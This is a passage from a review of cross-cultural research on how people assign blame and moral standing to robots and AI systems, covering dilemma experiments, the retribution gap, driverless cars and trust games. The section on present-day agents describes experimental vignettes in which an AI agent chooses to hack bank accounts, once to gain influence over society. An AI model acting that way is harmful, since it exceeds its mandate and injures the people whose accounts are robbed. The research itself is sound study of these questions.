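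These exclusions may matter more for the comparison between robot and human. Only the robot versions lost participants, about a fifth of them, because the objection "it's just a robot" doesn't apply to a repairman. Random assignment had made the groups alike, and removing sceptics from only the robot groups partly undid that. If the excluded people are counted as assigning zero blame, and were equally common in both robot versions, average blame for a robot that does nothing falls from 23.7 to about 18.6, still above the repairman's 14.3. Average blame for a robot that opens the chute falls from 42.4 to about 33.3, well below the repairman's 41.2. On these assumptions, people blame a robot slightly more than a human for letting miners die and clearly less for killing one.

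The national samples also differed in age, sex and how participants were recruited. The Japanese participants were students who took part as coursework, with an average age of 21 and more than twice as many men as women. The Americans were online workers with an average age of 37, and about half were women. Some of the ten-point difference in overall blame could therefore come from age or sex. The side-track experiment provides some evidence that the Japanese results don't depend on using students, because its participants were online workers with an average age of 46. About 16% of them disqualified the robot, close to the students' rate, and they too blamed it more than a human for doing nothing (30.4 against 22.0).

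### The retribution gap argument

Some of the people who would not blame the robot wanted to blame its designers instead. But the designers may have done nothing wrong. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues that this will leave many people wanting a punishment that nobody deserves. The argument has six steps, which in simplified form are:

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people want to blame and punish it, or somebody who answers for it. Many moral and legal philosophers think this is the right response.
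2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. So people will want to blame and punish robots or their makers.
4. Often, neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it.
5. If people are looking for somebody who deserves punishment and there is nobody, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will open retribution gaps.

A retribution gap, unlike a responsibility gap, depends on what people want, so the first step of Danaher's argument needs psychological evidence. Danaher cites experiments in which people pay to punish those who break a group's norms. Other experiments suggest that people match punishment to what the offender deserves, even when they say they care more about deterrence. Even a very safe machine will cause some harm if people use it for enough things, so the second step does not need to assume that robots are more dangerous than humans.

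The fourth step relies on much the same arguments that Matthias and Sparrow give for a responsibility gap. Danaher adds that severe punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and that a robot probably lacks the mental states for any of these. Its makers may be somewhat at fault, but large teams build such systems, so each person's share of the fault may be tiny compared with the harm. Compensation is easier to arrange, because someone can be liable without being at fault.

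Danaher argues that people who were content to blame a robot would only be fooling themselves into thinking they had found a culprit. He compares blaming a robot to Basil Fawlty, a hotel owner in a British sitcom, thrashing his broken-down car with a branch. The mine-train experiment makes such blame a more serious possibility, since most participants did not rule out the robot as a target of blame. Worse, manufacturers could design robots to attract blame that belongs to the company.

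A strict believer in retribution could also say that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this but warns that people may punish a scapegoat or lose faith in courts that refuse to punish anyone.

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, accepts that people want retribution but denies that this gives them any reason to exact it. Kraaijeveld adopts an evolutionary account in which anger at wrongdoers evolved because punishing them had useful effects, such as deterrence. On this account, the feeling that punishment is right regardless of its effects is no evidence that it is. As an example, Kraaijeveld cites attacks on Waymo's self-driving vans near Phoenix, Arizona, after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in the same state in 2018. Waymo's vans had nothing to do with the death. Kraaijeveld thinks people should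 train themselves not to act on retributive feelings, much as they might work on an unconscious prejudice.

This is a good reason not to punish someone merely to satisfy the public. It does not refute Danaher's prediction, because people may want a culprit whether or not they should. If the vandals in Arizona were angry about Herzberg's death, their vandalism is an example of what Danaher predicts.

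How widely the prediction holds may depend partly on culture. Danaher cites evidence that every human society punishes, but also mentions critics who think ideas of deserved punishment vary between cultures and can change. If they are right, the same accident could leave a wide retribution gap in one country and hardly any in another.

### A war crime in three countries

Kneer and Christen designed their experiment about the bombing of surrendering soldiers partly to test this argument. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the 307 participants' ratings of moral responsibility differed when the pilot was an AI system instead of a human.

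| | United States | Japan | Germany | Difference between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot more responsible than AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 | p = 0.088 |
| General more responsible after sending the AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 | p = 0.616 |
| Average for pilot and general together | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect | Not significant |

In all three countries, people held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one. Its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from the midpoint in Japan. Many people are evidently willing to hold a machine morally responsible for a death, even when they are asked separately about causal responsibility to keep them from confusing the two. Sparrow had expected people to resist the idea.

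In the war-crime story, the general's ratings rose by roughly as much as the pilot's fell, so the average for the two hardly changed. Kneer and Christen take this as support for Danaher. If ordinary people agreed with the philosophers who see a responsibility gap, they would have rated both the AI and the general near the bottom of the scale. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) also reports that people hold a team member more responsible for a bad outcome if the teammate is an AI rather than another human.

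That is reasonable evidence that people want to hold somebody responsible, but weaker evidence that they want retribution. The researchers did not ask whether anyone should be punished, and participants may have thought the general was at fault for trusting a machine with a bomber. Nyholm and other sceptics about responsibility gaps would agree with them. If they are right, the general can fairly be blamed and there is no responsibility gap.

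Kneer and Christen also describe the results as astonishingly homogeneous across the three countries. None of the tests for a difference in pattern was significant, but with only about fifty people per group, this is weak evidence that the countries agree. The human–AI difference for the pilot was almost twice as large in Germany (1.22) as in the United States (0.62). The margin of error on that gap of 0.60 is roughly 0.56 either way, so the true gap could be close to zero, or Germans could distinguish between human and AI pilots nearly three times as sharply as Americans do.

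If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations larger in one country than in another, a difference half the size of the American effect, a comparison with fifty people per group would detect it less than one time in five. Researchers would need roughly 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The German figure does not establish that Germans are different, since it is the most extreme of three and some spread is bound to arise by chance. The direction of the effect was the same in all three countries, for both the pilot and the general.

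### Why machines get more blame in some studies and less in others

Komatsu's team found that participants blamed the mining robot more than a human for failing to act, while Kneer and Christen found that participants held the AI pilot less responsible than a human for dropping a bomb. Two differences between the studies help reconcile these findings. The pilot acted, whereas the robot received extra blame only when it failed to act. Kneer and Christen also did not exclude participants for refusing to judge a machine, so anyone who thought the AI could not be responsible could lower its average. In the mine-train data, if people who refused to judge the robot are counted as assigning it zero blame, the robot also receives less blame than the human for acting.

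Blame for a machine may also depend on whether the story includes a human to blame. Stuart and Kneer's groundwater experiment measured blame as well as wrongness. When the polluted water made people ill, participants blamed the robot less than an employee or a company that had done the same thing. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did, although this difference was significant only when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047). This is surprising because humans usually get more blame for worse outcomes. The researchers favour the explanation that once somebody gets hurt, people look past the robot for a human who is really responsible. If so, the desire for a culprit that Danaher describes can reduce blame for the machine.

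Other studies find no general tendency to blame machines more or less. Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in *Who's to Blame?*. Participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed it, and the difference was similar for humans and machines. Even within driving, results conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than the human sharing the car when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

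The wording of the stories also affects the answers. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments with stories about humans and robots. When the stories described the robot in mental terms, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed those terms and clarified the question about responsibility, participants instead gave more praise for good consequences than blame for bad ones. The mining robot "recognizes" the danger and "decides" what to do, and the AI pilot is "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants are thus told that the machine can make decisions, which they might otherwise dispute. This may make people in every country look readier to blame machines than they would be after reading an ordinary accident report.

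### Present-day AI agents

AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer are no longer unusual, unlike robots that weigh one life against four. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in the United Kingdom and the United States about an agent that hacks bank accounts. In their first experiment, a user tells the agent only to make money, and the agent chooses to do it by hacking. On a blame scale from 0 to 100, the 50 participants gave the AI 78.4 and the user 45.

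A second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered the hacking, blame was 47.4 for the AI and 86.7 for the user. When the AI chose how to pursue the user's goal, blame for the AI rose to 73.7. Perhaps surprisingly, it did not rise further when the AI also chose the goal, reasoning that money would increase its influence over society.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Comparing the two experiments shows how people judge a human and an AI for the same act.

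| What the hacker did | Blame if the hacker is an AI | Blame if the hacker is a human |
|---|---|---|
| Was told to make money and chose to hack | 74 | 94 |
| Was told to hack and obeyed | 47 | 87 |

People blamed the human more in both cases, but the gap was twice as large when the hacker was following orders. Obedience lowered blame by 27 points for the AI but only 7 for the human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse, so a human who obeys seems to share the intention behind the order. The comparison is slightly rough because different people took part in each experiment, and those who judged the human hackers were older on average.

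Other evidence suggests that a machine's role strongly affects how much responsibility people assign to it. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* describes a legal decision in which an AI system played a small, moderate or large part. The AI's average responsibility rating rose from 1.99 to 4.76 out of 7 as its part grew. This difference is much larger than the national differences in the mine-train experiment, so comparing countries could easily mislead if participants in one imagined a more independent machine. Komatsu and his co-authors found that Japanese and American participants did picture somewhat different robots, with the Japanese more often imagining machine-like ones.

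### Beyond rich countries

Kneer and Christen note that the three countries they studied are all rich, industrialised democracies, and Carro and Lagnado warn that their own results may not apply outside developed countries. India has been a particularly large omission. In *From OECD to India*, Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) note that a review of fifty studies on culture and human–robot interaction included none with Indian participants.

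Their own experiment compared 302 people in India with 351 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Nearly three quarters of the OECD participants were in Europe. Everyone played the operator of a drone system on rescue or defence missions and had 30 seconds to make each decision. A human expert supported them on one mission and an AI on another, either by recommending an option or by making a choice that the operator could override. Participants then rated how responsible they, the expert or AI, and the AI's programmer and seller were for the outcome.

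OECD participants held the human expert more responsible than the AI, as Kneer and Christen found for the pilot. Indian participants held the two equally responsible, so the groups differed in how they divided responsibility, not only in how much they assigned. Indian participants still trusted the human expert more than the AI.

The result gives reason to doubt that the agreement among rich countries extends to the rest of the world, but it does not show that Indian culture is the cause. Agrawal and colleagues recruited the two groups through different online platforms. The Indian participants were on average ten years older, 24% of them were women compared with 58% of the OECD group, and 81% had studied mathematics compared with 36%. The task also involved no clear wrongdoing, because the experts always recommended either the option most likely to save somebody or the one expected to save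 the most people, and both are defensible. An Indian participant who holds an AI adviser as responsible as a human one for a reasonable gamble might still judge them differently for advising the bombing of prisoners.

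## How blame is shared among machine, user and maker

When an AI system harms someone, people can usually blame its user, the company that built it or whoever runs that company, as well as the machine itself. The drone experiment in India and the OECD suggested that countries may differ in how they divide responsibility as well as in how much they assign. Cultural psychologists had a group-based theory of such differences long before chatbots existed.

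### Blaming a group and its leader

Morris, Menon and Ames argue in *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency* that people learn from their culture what kinds of things can act. On this view, Americans mainly see individuals as agents, while people in some other cultures mainly see groups or non-human actors, such as deities or fate, as agents.

*Blaming leaders for organizational accidents* (Zemba, Young and Morris, 2006) describes a study in which Chinese, Korean and Japanese participants rated groups and individuals as equally able to "intend", "decide" and "plan", whereas North Americans and Western Europeans rated individuals higher. In another study it describes, Japanese newspapers covering corporate scandals pointed to features of the company more often than American newspapers did.

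Nobody can jail or humiliate a company. Zemba and her co-authors propose that people instead blame whoever currently leads it, even if that person had nothing to do with the harm. They call this proxy blame. One of their examples is a Japanese health minister who apologised and took a 20% pay cut in 1996 over blood products contaminated with HIV. The minister had joined the ministry long after the harm occurred.

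To test the idea, they gave 60 Japanese and 56 American students a story about a school cook who forgets to put eggs in the fridge, so a pupil gets food poisoning. In one version, the principal then retires and a new one takes over. The table shows how students who read that version rated each party's responsibility, from 1 to 4.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 3.94 | 3.87 |
| School | 2.94 | 3.84 |
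| Former principal | 2.32 | 3.13 |
| New principal | 1.29 | 2.16 |

Japanese students held the new principal more responsible and were more willing to cut the new principal's salary. But a 2 on this scale meant "not much", so the average Japanese student was far from condemning an innocent person. The cook's ratings were almost the same in both countries, which suggests that the Japanese students blamed the school and its principals more without blaming the cook less. However, the cook's ratings were so close to the top of the scale that there was little room for a difference to appear.

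A second story gives better evidence of a difference in pattern. Two lakeside factories each release a harmless waste, and the two wastes unexpectedly combine into a poison. When the factories belonged to separate companies, American students rated the chief executives' responsibility at 5.9 out of 10, and Japanese students rated it at 6.9. When the companies had merged after the release, the American rating was 5.0 and the Japanese rating was 8.4. The merger could not have helped the executives prevent the harm, but it put them in charge of the organisation that now contained both factories.

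Asian American students also gave the executives a higher rating after a merger (6.1 against 5.1), while European Americans gave them a lower one (3.9 against 5.6). Both groups live under American law, so differences between legal systems probably don't explain everything. But only about ten students from each group read each version of the story.

### What the theory predicts for AI

Suppose a bank's AI agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account. If the theory applies here, people in Japan would probably blame the bank more than Americans would. They would also probably place some of that blame on its chief executive, even one who arrived after the bank installed the agent. The same reasoning applies to the company that developed the model.

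The story about the cook doesn't support the conclusion that the customer and the machine should get less blame. They might get a smaller share of a larger total and so receive as much blame as before.

The company's connection to the task should matter too. When Zemba and colleagues asked adults near Tokyo about a delivery driver who hit a pedestrian, respondents rated the employer's responsibility at 3.5 out of 4 if the driver was working and 2 or less if the driver was off duty. People may similarly blame an AI developer less if somebody downloads its model and runs it for their own purposes.

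The theory is less clear about the machine. People who readily see groups as agents may blame the company behind the machine instead. But if their culture also recognises non-human agents, as Morris and colleagues say some cultures do, they might be more willing to blame the machine itself.

Nobody seems to have tested these predictions directly on AI. The closest attempt is Shiraishi (白石, 2026), *自動運転 AI へのリスク許容度が責任帰属判断に与える影響の分析*, a Japanese master's thesis about self-driving cars with roughly 100 respondents per survey version in each language. In the survey's scenario, a car fails to switch to its bad-weather mode during a typhoon and hits a pedestrian. English-language respondents mostly blamed the manufacturer, while Japanese respondents spread responsibility more evenly among the user, the manufacturer and the AI. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts about companies.

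The thesis is too unreliable to be strong evidence, though. It reports regression results for the two language groups that are identical to the last decimal place, and which group blamed the AI more often depends on whether the story put the respondent or a character named Suzuki in the driver's seat.

Another cultural explanation for why a Japanese user might get more of the blame is that Japanese people may tend to attribute failures to themselves. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023) cites evidence of this tendency and suggests that people elsewhere might blame a robot more than themselves, but it could not check this because all its participants were Japanese. If this suggestion is right, the results of comparisons between countries could depend on whether participants imagine themselves or a stranger using the machine.

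### Credit and blame for AI-written text

The evidence on how people judge the user is better. In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) ran the same experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin writes the post by hand, generates it with a standard language model, or uses a personalised model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

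The researchers expected that relying on AI would reduce credit more than blame. Credit usually requires effort or skill, but carelessness is enough for blame, and publishing a post after a quick skim is careless whoever or whatever wrote it. They also expected a personalised model to restore some credit, because it draws on Robin's earlier work.

The table shows how Robin's ratings changed, in points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

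| | US | UK | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credit:** standard model instead of no AI | −24.7* | −18.5* | −11.8* | no data |
| **Credit:** personalised instead of standard model | +17.6* | +14.3* | +5.1 | +17.6* |
| **Blame:** standard model instead of no AI | +5.5 | +11.4* | −3.1 | no data |
| **Blame:** personalised instead of standard model | −2.7 | +1.8 | +5.3* | +3.7 |

A programming error spoiled the Singapore data on writing without AI. In the other three countries, Robin got less credit when using a standard model than when writing without AI. Using a personalised model reduced credit by less, and that reduction was not significant. In all four countries, Robin got more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one. Earp and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this difference because participants rated credit and blame on separate scales.

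The clearest exception is China, where personalisation made little difference to credit. The effect was significant in America but not in China, and the two countries probably do differ, because the American effect was about 12 points larger, with a margin of error of roughly 10. Singapore's effect was the same size as America's, so this is not a division between East and West.

British participants stand out for blaming Robin more when AI wrote the harmful post. The British increase is not reliably larger than the American one (a gap of 6 points, give or take 8), but it differs from the slight decrease in China (a gap of 14.5 points, give or take 7). Earp and colleagues did not predict this and can't explain it. The evidence that Chinese participants assigned more blame for using a personalised model is even weaker, since that increase stopped being significant when the researchers adjusted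 for participants' experience with AI and attitudes to technology.

One American participant argued for blaming the user: "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Participants rated only Robin, so the experiment cannot show whether they also held the AI or its developer responsible, or who gained the credit that Robin lost.

### Driverless cars in China and South Korea

Robin could have read the post before publishing it. A passenger in a driverless car can do much less to prevent harm, so the passenger's case is a harder test of how far people will hold a user responsible.

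In *Human and machine drivers*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023) asked 1,657 people in China and South Korea about imaginary crashes based on the one in which a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg. The human in the car was either a supervisor, a backup driver ready to take over, or a passenger. The more the car did for itself, the less responsible participants held the human, partly because they thought the human had less control. This was true in both countries and for both injuries and deaths. When the human and the car had shared the driving and both had made mistakes, participants wanted the driver and the manufacturer to share responsibility.

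*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024), by the same researchers, reports seven experiments with 2,668 people. The experiments compared three people whose vehicle injures a pedestrian: the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, and a passenger in a taxi with a human driver. Participants in both countries held the two people using driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger, although none of the three was driving. They did so even when the user was not in the car.

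These results are compatible, because the user's responsibility falls as the car takes over but stays above that of a passenger sitting behind a human driver. Zhai and colleagues found that participants expected users of driverless cars to foresee what might happen if they used one, rather than crediting them with more control.

Another possible explanation is that a driverless taxi has no driver to blame, so people blame the nearest human, the passenger. Someone who already blames the passenger may then say that the passenger should have seen the accident coming. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the excessive responsibility that falls on the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* looks for a similar effect among mock jurors.

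The agreement between Chinese and South Korean participants does not show whether people in other regions would judge the same way. Without a Western sample, it also cannot show whether East Asian participants blame car makers more than Americans would.

### How other culprits affect the user's blame

Experiments that do not compare countries can still show what shifts blame from one party to another. In the bank-hacking experiments by Carro and Lagnado, participants blamed an AI more than its user when the user asked only for money and the AI chose to steal it. They also thought the AI was better able than the user to foresee the losses (67.9 versus 38.1 out of 100). When they explained their answers, about a quarter mentioned intent or foresight, and nearly a fifth mentioned a broken norm.

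In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. In one version, the user orders the hacking, and the developer released the AI to stay ahead of competitors despite learning from security tests that it could attack banks. In the other, the user only asks for money and leaves the AI unsupervised, and the developer skipped the tests.

Adding a culpable developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. The drop was largest when the AI chose to hack, even though the user had failed to supervise it. Participants judged the developer about as harshly for skipping the tests as for ignoring their results, so a company may not escape much blame by avoiding learning what its model can do.

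Carro and Lagnado also told other participants that the AI had two parts, a language model that plans the theft and a tool that carries it out. The table shows average blame, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the user had asked only for money.

| | One AI system | AI described as two parts |
|---|---|---|
| User | 49.7 | 28.2 |
| AI system | 73.7 | |
| Language model | | 69.9 |
| Tool | | 79.3 |
| **Total** | **123.4** | **177.4** |

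The user behaved no better in the second version but received 21 points less blame. Splitting the AI did not reduce the blame for a user who had ordered the theft, which stayed around 90. Each experiment had different participants, and those who read about the two-part system were older on average, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

This matters for comparisons between countries because people learn about accidents from accounts that name some parties and leave out others. If Japanese newspapers say more about the company behind an accident, as they did with corporate scandals, their readers may blame the user less even if they view machines the same way as readers elsewhere.

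### Whether a humanlike AI takes blame off people

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether a company could escape blame by making its AI seem more like a person. The first study used cases based on real events, such as photo software labelling Black people as gorillas. Each of the 180 participants read three cases, rated how much of a mind the AI had, from 1 to 7, and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government.

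For each extra point of mind they perceived in the AI, participants assigned it about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 points less. The programmer's and government's shares did not change significantly. Experience predicted the AI's share better than agency did, which is surprising because deserved punishment was linked mainly to agency in the survey by Gray and her co-authors. Perhaps most people will grant a machine some ability to plan, so whether they blame it depends on whether they think it can feel.

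These were only correlations, so Joo next varied how the AI was described. Some participants read about a program that had put hospital staff in the wrong order for COVID-19 vaccines. Others read about the same program, but it was called Tay and described as a tall 30-year-old who likes coffee, hiking and *Star Wars*. Participants who read the second description attributed more of a mind to the AI and blamed it more. This time participants rated each party separately on a 7-point scale, and the other parties were not blamed significantly less.

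In the third study, participants again divided 100% of the responsibility. They gave more to an AI called Tony, who plays the guitar and "can make intentional decisions", than to an unnamed algorithm, and they gave the company less when the AI was Tony. Both results just reached significance, but only because Joo used one-sided tests, which test for a difference in the predicted direction. Neither would be significant with the usual two-sided tests (p is about 0.09 for each). The company still got more of the responsibility than the AI.

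There is fairly good evidence that people blame an AI more when it is humanlike, but only weak evidence that this protects the company. A 2021 Japanese study by Shiraishi, Tanibe and Karasawa even suggests the opposite. People who saw more of a mind in a self-driving car attributed a fatal accident more to its manufacturer, perhaps because they regarded the car's mind as something the manufacturer had made and should answer for.

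Motives also affect how people assign responsibility. Joo cites a 2024 study by Dong and Bocian in which people held an AI responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. A user who says "the AI did it" may therefore convince few others.

### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Joo's results differed between studies partly because participants had to assign blame in different ways. Participants who must divide 100% of the blame can give more to one party only by giving less to another, while those who rate each party separately can give everyone more. Separate ratings are closer to how people usually think about fault, since two burglars who rob a house together are not each half to blame.

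The method can matter a lot. Suppose, for example, that describing an AI as humanlike raises its blame from 1 to 3 and changes nothing else.

| | Plain software: blame | Plain software: share | Humanlike AI: blame | Humanlike AI: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| Programmer | 4 | 40% | 4 | 33% |
| Company | 5 | 50% | 5 | 42% |

The company's share of the blame falls by eight percentage points, although people's opinion of the company does not improve. A researcher who measured only shares of blame might conclude that people were using the AI as a scapegoat.

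However, blame can shift between parties even when participants rate each one separately instead of dividing a fixed total. In Carro and Lagnado's study, which used separate ratings, the user's blame fell when the story included a developer. Zhai and colleagues found that automation lowered the responsibility assigned to the human driver whether participants rated it or divided it up. In Kneer and Christen's war-crime story, which also used separate scales, the general gained about as much responsibility as the pilot lost. People seem to excuse one party partly because another looks more at fault, without keeping the total blame constant.

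People who don't think a machine can be blamed sometimes blame its user and maker less too. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants who described the car as a mere machine, and so not something to blame, tended to hold both the driver and the manufacturer less responsible. They may have seen the crash as an accident.

The choice of method could create or hide a difference between countries. In the school story, the cook got nearly the same rating in Japan as in the United States. But if each rating is measured from the bottom of the scale, the cook received 45% of the blame that American students assigned and only 32% of the blame that Japanese students assigned. When Zemba and her co-authors adjusted for how students in each country used the scale, they found that the American sample held the cook significantly more responsible. Similarly,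 in a survey that asks people to divide responsibility for an AI accident, Japanese respondents might appear to blame the machine less only because they blame the company more.

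## Whether people think a machine can be wronged

The experiments on blame concern harm that machines do to people, but people also mistreat machines. In 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics posted a video of its staff kicking a robotic dog called Spot to show how well it kept its balance. As Ikari, Sato and colleagues recount in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (2023), some viewers condemned the violence and others ridiculed them for minding. The viewers disagreed about whether Spot has moral standing, meaning whether people can wrong it.

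Adults can wrong an infant even though it makes no sense to blame one. Schools and companies are closer to the opposite case, because people hold them responsible but few think they can suffer. The Japanese students who read about the food poisoning held the school almost as responsible as the cook. So people may readily blame robots without worrying about hurting them, as the survey by Gray and her co-authors suggested. The US residents surveyed by Ladak and colleagues rated AI systems low on experience and between inanimate objects and ants on agency.

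An act can be wrong without wronging the thing it damages. Someone who slashes a painting wrongs its owner but cannot wrong the painting. Kicking Spot might be wrong because Spot is expensive, or because kicking something doglike could make a person crueller to real dogs. People give Spot moral standing only if they think Spot itself is a victim. Experiments often don't capture this difference, because researchers ask whether an act is acceptable without asking who the victim is.

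### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, tested how people treat a machine when they can profit from treating it badly. They recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people in the United States from an earlier study. Each participant played one round of one game for real money and knew whether the other player was a person or an AI.

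About two thirds of them played the Trust game, which has two steps:

1. Player one can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate and leave the outcome to player two.
2. If player one cooperates, player two can either share, which gives both players 70 points, or take 100 points and leave player one with nothing.

The others played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 30 points if both defect, and more if both cooperate. But a player gets more points by defecting whatever the other does, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing.

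The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role. The researchers told participants that it was being developed to respond to the outcomes of its decisions much as people do.

In the Trust game, a Japanese participant who plays second may learn that the AI has cooperated. At 2 yen per point, the participant then earns ¥140 by sharing or ¥200 by taking everything, so sharing costs ¥60, or about 54 US cents at the time. That sacrifice would give a human partner ¥140 instead of nothing, but it gives nobody anything when the partner is an AI, because no human received the money for the AI's points. The participant also already knows what the AI chose, so a selfish choice can't be a precaution against a selfish partner.

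The table shows how many people cooperated in each role.

| | Japan: human partner | Japan: AI partner | US: human partner | US: AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, player one | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, player two | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

People in both countries were willing to rely on the AI when they played first. When the AI had already cooperated and participants could take advantage of it, Americans shared with it less than half as often as with a human. In Japan, the drop was ten percentage points and not statistically significant. The gap between human and AI partners was significantly larger in the United States than in Japan (p = 0.006).

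The Prisoner's Dilemma results are weaker evidence than they seem. The drop among Americans was significant only in a one-sided test. Among people who expected their partner to cooperate, the effect of partner type did not differ significantly between the countries (p = 0.334). Most of the evidence therefore comes from the people who played second in the Trust game.

### Guilt about exploiting an AI

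After each game, participants rated their emotions from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a cooperative human rated their guilt at 1.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for those who had exploited an AI. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5, and they felt about as much guilt after exploiting a human. They still reported high happiness, averaging 5.1, compared with 5.7 for the Americans.

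These ratings come only from people who had exploited their partner. In the Trust game, 44% of the Japanese participants and 66% of the Americans who could exploit an AI did so. If people who expect to feel guilty tend to share instead, the ratings leave out more of them in Japan and could understate the difference between the countries. But Japanese participants also reported more anger and disappointment than Americans after exploiting a human. The evidence that the countries differ specifically in guilt towards machines is modest (p = 0.031), and it weakened when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, religiosity and experience with game theory or economics (p = 0.072).

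Karpus and colleagues describe exploitation of AI as absent in Japan, but their data don't establish this. When they combined the relevant choices from both games, 61% of Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. Their study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The results support the more limited claim that Japanese participants exploited AI less than Americans did.

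The translation may also have made the AI seem more humanlike in Japan. The English instructions described it as "sensitive to outcomes of its decisions", which could be true of a thermostat. The Japanese verb, *ki ni suru*, can also mean "to mind" or "to worry about". The researchers translated key passages back into English to check the meaning, but that could easily miss this difference.

It is also unclear whom the Japanese participants felt guilty towards. The researchers suggest that these participants may have been more likely to imagine a human who would gain or lose from the AI's score, or more concerned about their own reputation. In either case, guilt about exploiting the AI would not mean they thought it could be wronged.

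Outside the laboratory, how people treat a machine usually affects a human, such as the passenger in a driverless taxi. Karpus and colleagues cite other research showing that people share more with a computer when they know its winnings go to a person. An American who would cheat a program for 60 cents might still give way to that taxi, so the gap between the countries could be smaller on the road than in the game.

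The Japanese data date from June to August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and the American data are older. People who now use AI agents every day may treat them differently. The Japanese result also doesn't necessarily hold across East Asia. Karpus and colleagues cite a study in which people in China found it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles in traffic than vehicles with human drivers, which is closer to the American pattern than to the Japanese one.

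### Shooting at a robot in the woods

Ikari and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan about more obvious mistreatment. They took 13 short descriptions of people hurting or insulting somebody and replaced the victim with a robot. In one, a person keeps firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods. Participants looked at pictures of three humanoid robots, then rated each act from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable).

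Japanese participants found the acts less acceptable, by 0.54 standard deviations on average. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 70% of the Japanese participants would disapprove more than the average American. The difference is substantial, but many Americans still object to shooting at robots more than the typical Japanese person does.

The researchers did not ask about the same acts with human victims. Japanese participants might have rated those as less acceptable too, in which case the difference would have little to do with robots. However, the American participants scored higher on a questionnaire about empathy for other people, which is some evidence against that explanation. The game experiment by Karpus's team did include human partners, and its results also count against it, so it is fairly likely that the two countries differ in how people treat machines in particular.

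Ikari's team also expected the link between religious belief and moral care for robots to differ between the two countries, and it did, though only slightly. They measured belief with statements about God and other supernatural things. In the United States, people whose belief was one standard deviation stronger showed 0.07 standard deviations less care for robots, while in Japan they showed 0.08 more. The link between care and how often people went to a church, temple or shrine did not differ significantly between the countries.

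These effects are tiny compared with the gap between the countries. With more than 1,800 people in each group, even a relationship too weak to predict how a particular believer feels about robots will reach statistical significance. Religious belief also stopped being a significant predictor once the researchers controlled for more specific values. The most important of these in the United States was anthropocentrism, the view that humans are at the centre of the world and that their well-being is its ultimate purpose. A score one standard deviation higher on anthropocentrism went with 0.22 standard deviations less care in the United States and about 0.06 less in Japan.

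### A shared rule and different beliefs

People in Japan and the United States might disagree about robots because they have different moral principles, or because they apply the same principle to different beliefs about robots. Suppose people in two countries agree that a thing's moral standing is proportional to how much it can feel. On a scale from 0 to 10, both countries rate a dog's capacity to feel at 8, but one rates a robot's at 2 and the other at 4. They will disagree about how bad it is to hurt the robot, although they agree about dogs and the principle.

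*The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* (Jaeger and Bosten, 2026) provides the best evidence that such a principle is widespread. Jaeger and Bosten surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines, because most earlier research had used Western participants and produced mixed results. In every country, the moral standing people gave an entity was more closely related to how sentient they thought it was, meaning how able to feel pleasure and pain, than to the agency or other abilities they thought it had.

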